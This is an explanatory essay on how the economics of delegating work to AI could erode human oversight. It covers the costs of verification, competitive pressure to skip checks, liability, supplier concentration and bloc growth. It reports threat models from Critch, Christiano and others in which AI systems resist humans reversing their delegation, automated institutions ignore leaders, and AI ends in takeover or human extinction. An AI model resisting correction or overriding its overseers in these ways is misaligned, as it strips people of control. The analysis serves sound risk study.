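Rules inside companies slow delegation too. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), 48% said agents acted across their workflows, but 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI.

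### The cost of checking

Once an AI can do a job for a few cents, checking the work may cost far more than the job itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the time people have for checking will become the main limit on economic growth. Its model compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. The danger lies in tasks that AI can do cheaply but that people can't afford to check. The paper notes that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced results people could check in seconds.

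Suppose a company has 100 reviewers who can each check 50 decisions a day. If its agents make 10,000 decisions a day, the reviewers can check half of them. If the number of decisions doubles every year and the company hires no more reviewers, after five years the reviewers can check only about 1.6% of the decisions.

The company may not need to check more than that. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 5,000 will usually give an estimate within about 0.3 percentage points of the true rate, however many decisions the agents make. Sampling therefore lets the company monitor ordinary mistakes with little reviewing, but it works badly for rare disasters. If one decision in a million would ruin the company, the reviewers would see one about every 200 days, and they might not recognise it.

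Sampling also fails when the reviewers can't tell a good decision from a bad one. They can then approve plans on trust, or reject every plan they don't understand and lose whatever the AI does better than people. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano observes that people already trust many systems they don't understand, such as an Amazon warehouse, and does not think this is necessarily bad. But somebody at Amazon can usually explain what the warehouse is doing, and customers soon notice if their parcels don't arrive. If a country let AI redesign its pensions, there might be nobody who could explain the new system, and people might not notice soon if it was failing.

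Catalini and colleagues also expect good reviewers to become scarcer. People become experts partly by doing routine work when they are young, and AI is taking over that work. Experienced staff help train their own replacements by recording what they know. Companies could use AI to check AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots, as the shopkeeper and its manager apparently did in Project Vend.

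This argument is theoretical, and its result depends on checking being a lot of work. In some fields it now takes much less, because computers can check mathematical proofs and run thousands of software tests. The argument is most convincing for decisions whose results take years to appear, including many of those involved in running an economy.

### Pressure from competitors

Suppose a wholesaler makes 60 cents on each order before paying for checks or mistakes. An AI agent handles the orders, and a person can check each one for 50 cents and catch any mistake. One unchecked order in a thousand goes badly wrong, which costs the wholesaler $100 and other people $900. Each check therefore prevents an average of $1 of damage, but only 10 cents of that would fall on the wholesaler. The wholesaler keeps 10 cents an order if it checks them all and an average of 50 cents if it checks none. A rival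 that doesn't check can therefore cut its price by 40 cents and still earn as much per order as a wholesaler that does.

Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to face this choice and to deploy AI that nobody has properly checked. In the example, the pressure to skip checks depends on who pays for mistakes. If each mistake cost the wholesaler itself $1,000, the firm that skipped the checks would fall behind.

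In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch tells stories in which this kind of pressure ends in human extinction. In the first, several companies sell software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, and robots replace their remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages.

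Each firm is roughly maximising production, and goods are so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that the firms are doing harm. By the time people realise where this is leading, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then retells the story with different actors in each role. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep the firms' business, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules grow faster, and the stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. People die out in every version. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which will arrive no matter who leads or whether someone wanders off for a while. Shutting down one company's AI may achieve little,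 because another company can take over its role. Critch would also try to reduce the competitive pressure.

These stories would work equally well with one network or a thousand. Their weak point is the assumption that governments eventually fall behind. A government could require human approval at every bank or power company at once, so that no domestic firm lost business by complying. Such a rule would be harder to impose on firms that compete with foreign ones.

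The related "gradual disempowerment" argument extends the problem to politics and culture. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes it as a danger even if developers prevent AI from seeking power. Firms have needed workers and customers, and governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had some reason to care about what people want. That reason weakens if AI does the work and automated companies pay most of the taxes. Votes and consumer choices may also matter less, and a loss of influence in one area can speed up losses in others. For example, rich automated companies might fund the media that shape how people vote.

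This argument doesn't need a single network either. 80,000 Hours notes that people disagree about how serious the problem is. Citizens with trustworthy AI advisers could ask them where events were heading and organise while they still had the power to change course. But a government that spends weeks debating decisions its rivals' AI systems make in seconds would be under pressure to give up those debates.

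Christiano's *What failure looks like* adds that some countries may slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Leaders who stay in office may find that automated institutions ignore their orders. Christiano thinks this could happen whether the AI runs on one computer or consists of many systems interacting across an economy. Christiano also thinks avoiding end-to-end training might help, because people would understand the systems better and so have more control over them.

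Taking work back from AIs could be very difficult. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". Nearly everyone doing anything in the world would then be an AI, and those AIs might not want people to reverse the change. If enough of them opposed a reversal, they could prevent it even if they weren't copies of one network.

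Christiano does not think such an outcome is inevitable. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failing to make AI try to do what people want would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, and stressed that the number was made up. He thought several things might each prevent a disaster. For example, the technical problem could turn out to be easy, or people could decline to build systems they knew to be dangerous.

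### Liability and insurance

Courts could make the wholesaler pay for all the damage it causes. Mistakes would then cost it an average of $1 for each unchecked order, so it would save money by paying 50 cents for the check. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that work this way. They also expect insuring AI's work to become a valuable business.

Liability is less effective against very large losses. A firm worth $50 million that causes $5 billion of damage can pay for only 1% of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the damage. Courts may also struggle to trace harm that builds up slowly through thousands of firms, as it does in Critch's stories.

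Insurers could fill part of this gap by refusing to cover firms that don't check their agents. They would also have a reason to discourage reliance on a single network. If a thousand insured firms all used copies of one model, a single fault could produce a thousand claims in the same week, whereas accidents involving unrelated models would mostly happen at different times. An insurer might therefore charge less to a firm that used a less common model, though this would help only if the model was reliable.

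### Owners and suppliers

Companies have owners, who can replace an AI manager as they would a human one. This is an obstacle to a network taking control against everyone's wishes, but a weaker one to gradual delegation, because owners who earn more by leaving the AI alone will often do so. If the owners of one AI company keep control of it, they may gain enormous power themselves.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes that possibility as an unlikely but very serious risk. Carvalho expects governments to help AI companies grow, because they want economic growth and fear losing to foreign rivals. The companies might get looser rules on land, energy and data, along with public money and protection from spies. In return, they would become closely tied to the security services. A government might also restrict competition at home so that its strongest companies could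 concentrate on beating China.

With cheap capital and favourable rules, these companies could buy power stations, chip makers and the firms that turn AI into business software. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole" because it draws in more and more of the economy. The companies could also take the profits of firms they didn't own. Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost $5 million a year with AI that costs $1 million. Once the staff have left, an AI supplier without competitors could raise its price to nearly $5 million, or higher if hiring new staff would take a long time.

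The same companies could threaten to cut off any customer, or even a whole country. They could also secretly supply a disfavoured customer with worse agents, and the customer might never be able to prove it.

Rival suppliers would greatly weaken this power. If another company offered an equally good model for $1 million and switching cost $500,000, the first supplier could extract little more than that $500,000 before the firm left. Carvalho thought such competition had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and showed that others could match leading American models at much lower cost. If small organisations could run the best AI on their own computers, threatening to cut them off would have little effect. Even then, a few companies that sold popular applications could become very powerful.

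Carvalho's scenario requires a small number of suppliers, but each could own many different networks, so the scenario is more about a single owner than a single AI. A network would be in charge only if its owners had stopped making the important decisions themselves or could no longer change what it did.

### States that refuse to depend on a supplier

Governments have strong reasons to avoid relying on a network that someone else controls, even if the supplier is domestic. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In September 2026 a US federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, with the majority accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California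 had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

A government that objects to a supplier's influence over military software would presumably object much more strongly to that supplier having influence over the whole economy. But the case concerns only the state's own purchases, and private firms may be willing to depend on a supplier even if their government fears that dependence.

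American firms have done this with Chinese models, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives. The firms chose the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to keep them out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American alternatives.

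Firms can download the weights of these models and run them on their own computers, so the developer can't cut off a copy that a firm already has. But copies that nobody has retrained would still share the developer's choices and mistakes. A country could therefore be independent of a foreign supplier while many of its firms still relied on the same foreign network.

Smaller countries have fewer options. Carvalho expects some of America's allies to rely on American AI instead of paying to develop their own, much as they partly rely on America for defence. Poorer countries may have no realistic alternative to an American or Chinese supplier. If the largest states refused, there could then be two or three systems, each serving many countries.

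### A few blocs or a world system

Such a division would prevent a world system only for as long as no bloc overtook the others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how one might do so without a war. If AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can use its output to build more of them, and they can then produce still more output. Growth may therefore speed up as an economy gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

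Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, Y(t) is its size after t years, and k sets how strongly growth depends on size.

Suppose one economy starts at size 2 and another at size 1, with k at 0.01. At first they grow at 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years the larger economy is six times as large as the smaller, and after 49 years it is 51 times as large. This shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming, although the formula can't hold for much longer because it gives infinite output in year 50.

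Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading together. Forethought thinks a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already have that much. If its lead in AI raised the United States' share as much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's, it might reach about 70% alone.

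A single company would find it much harder. Forethought imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and has acquired $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company's capital would have to double every month for nine months to overtake the rest of the world's, and its monopoly might not last that long. Forethought had estimated that such capital would take about a year to double soon after human-level AI arrives, though it later considered faster growth more plausible. The government would also have good reasons to step in before the company acquired so much industrial power.

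Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious obstacle to a single winner. Countries that are behind can copy discoveries, reverse-engineer machines and train their own models on the outputs of better ones. To stop them, the leading bloc would have to give up profitable sales, and its companies would have strong reasons to keep selling.

The leader's AI might, for example, direct workers building advanced robots in German factories. The network would then control more of the world's work, but the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them would be in Germany.
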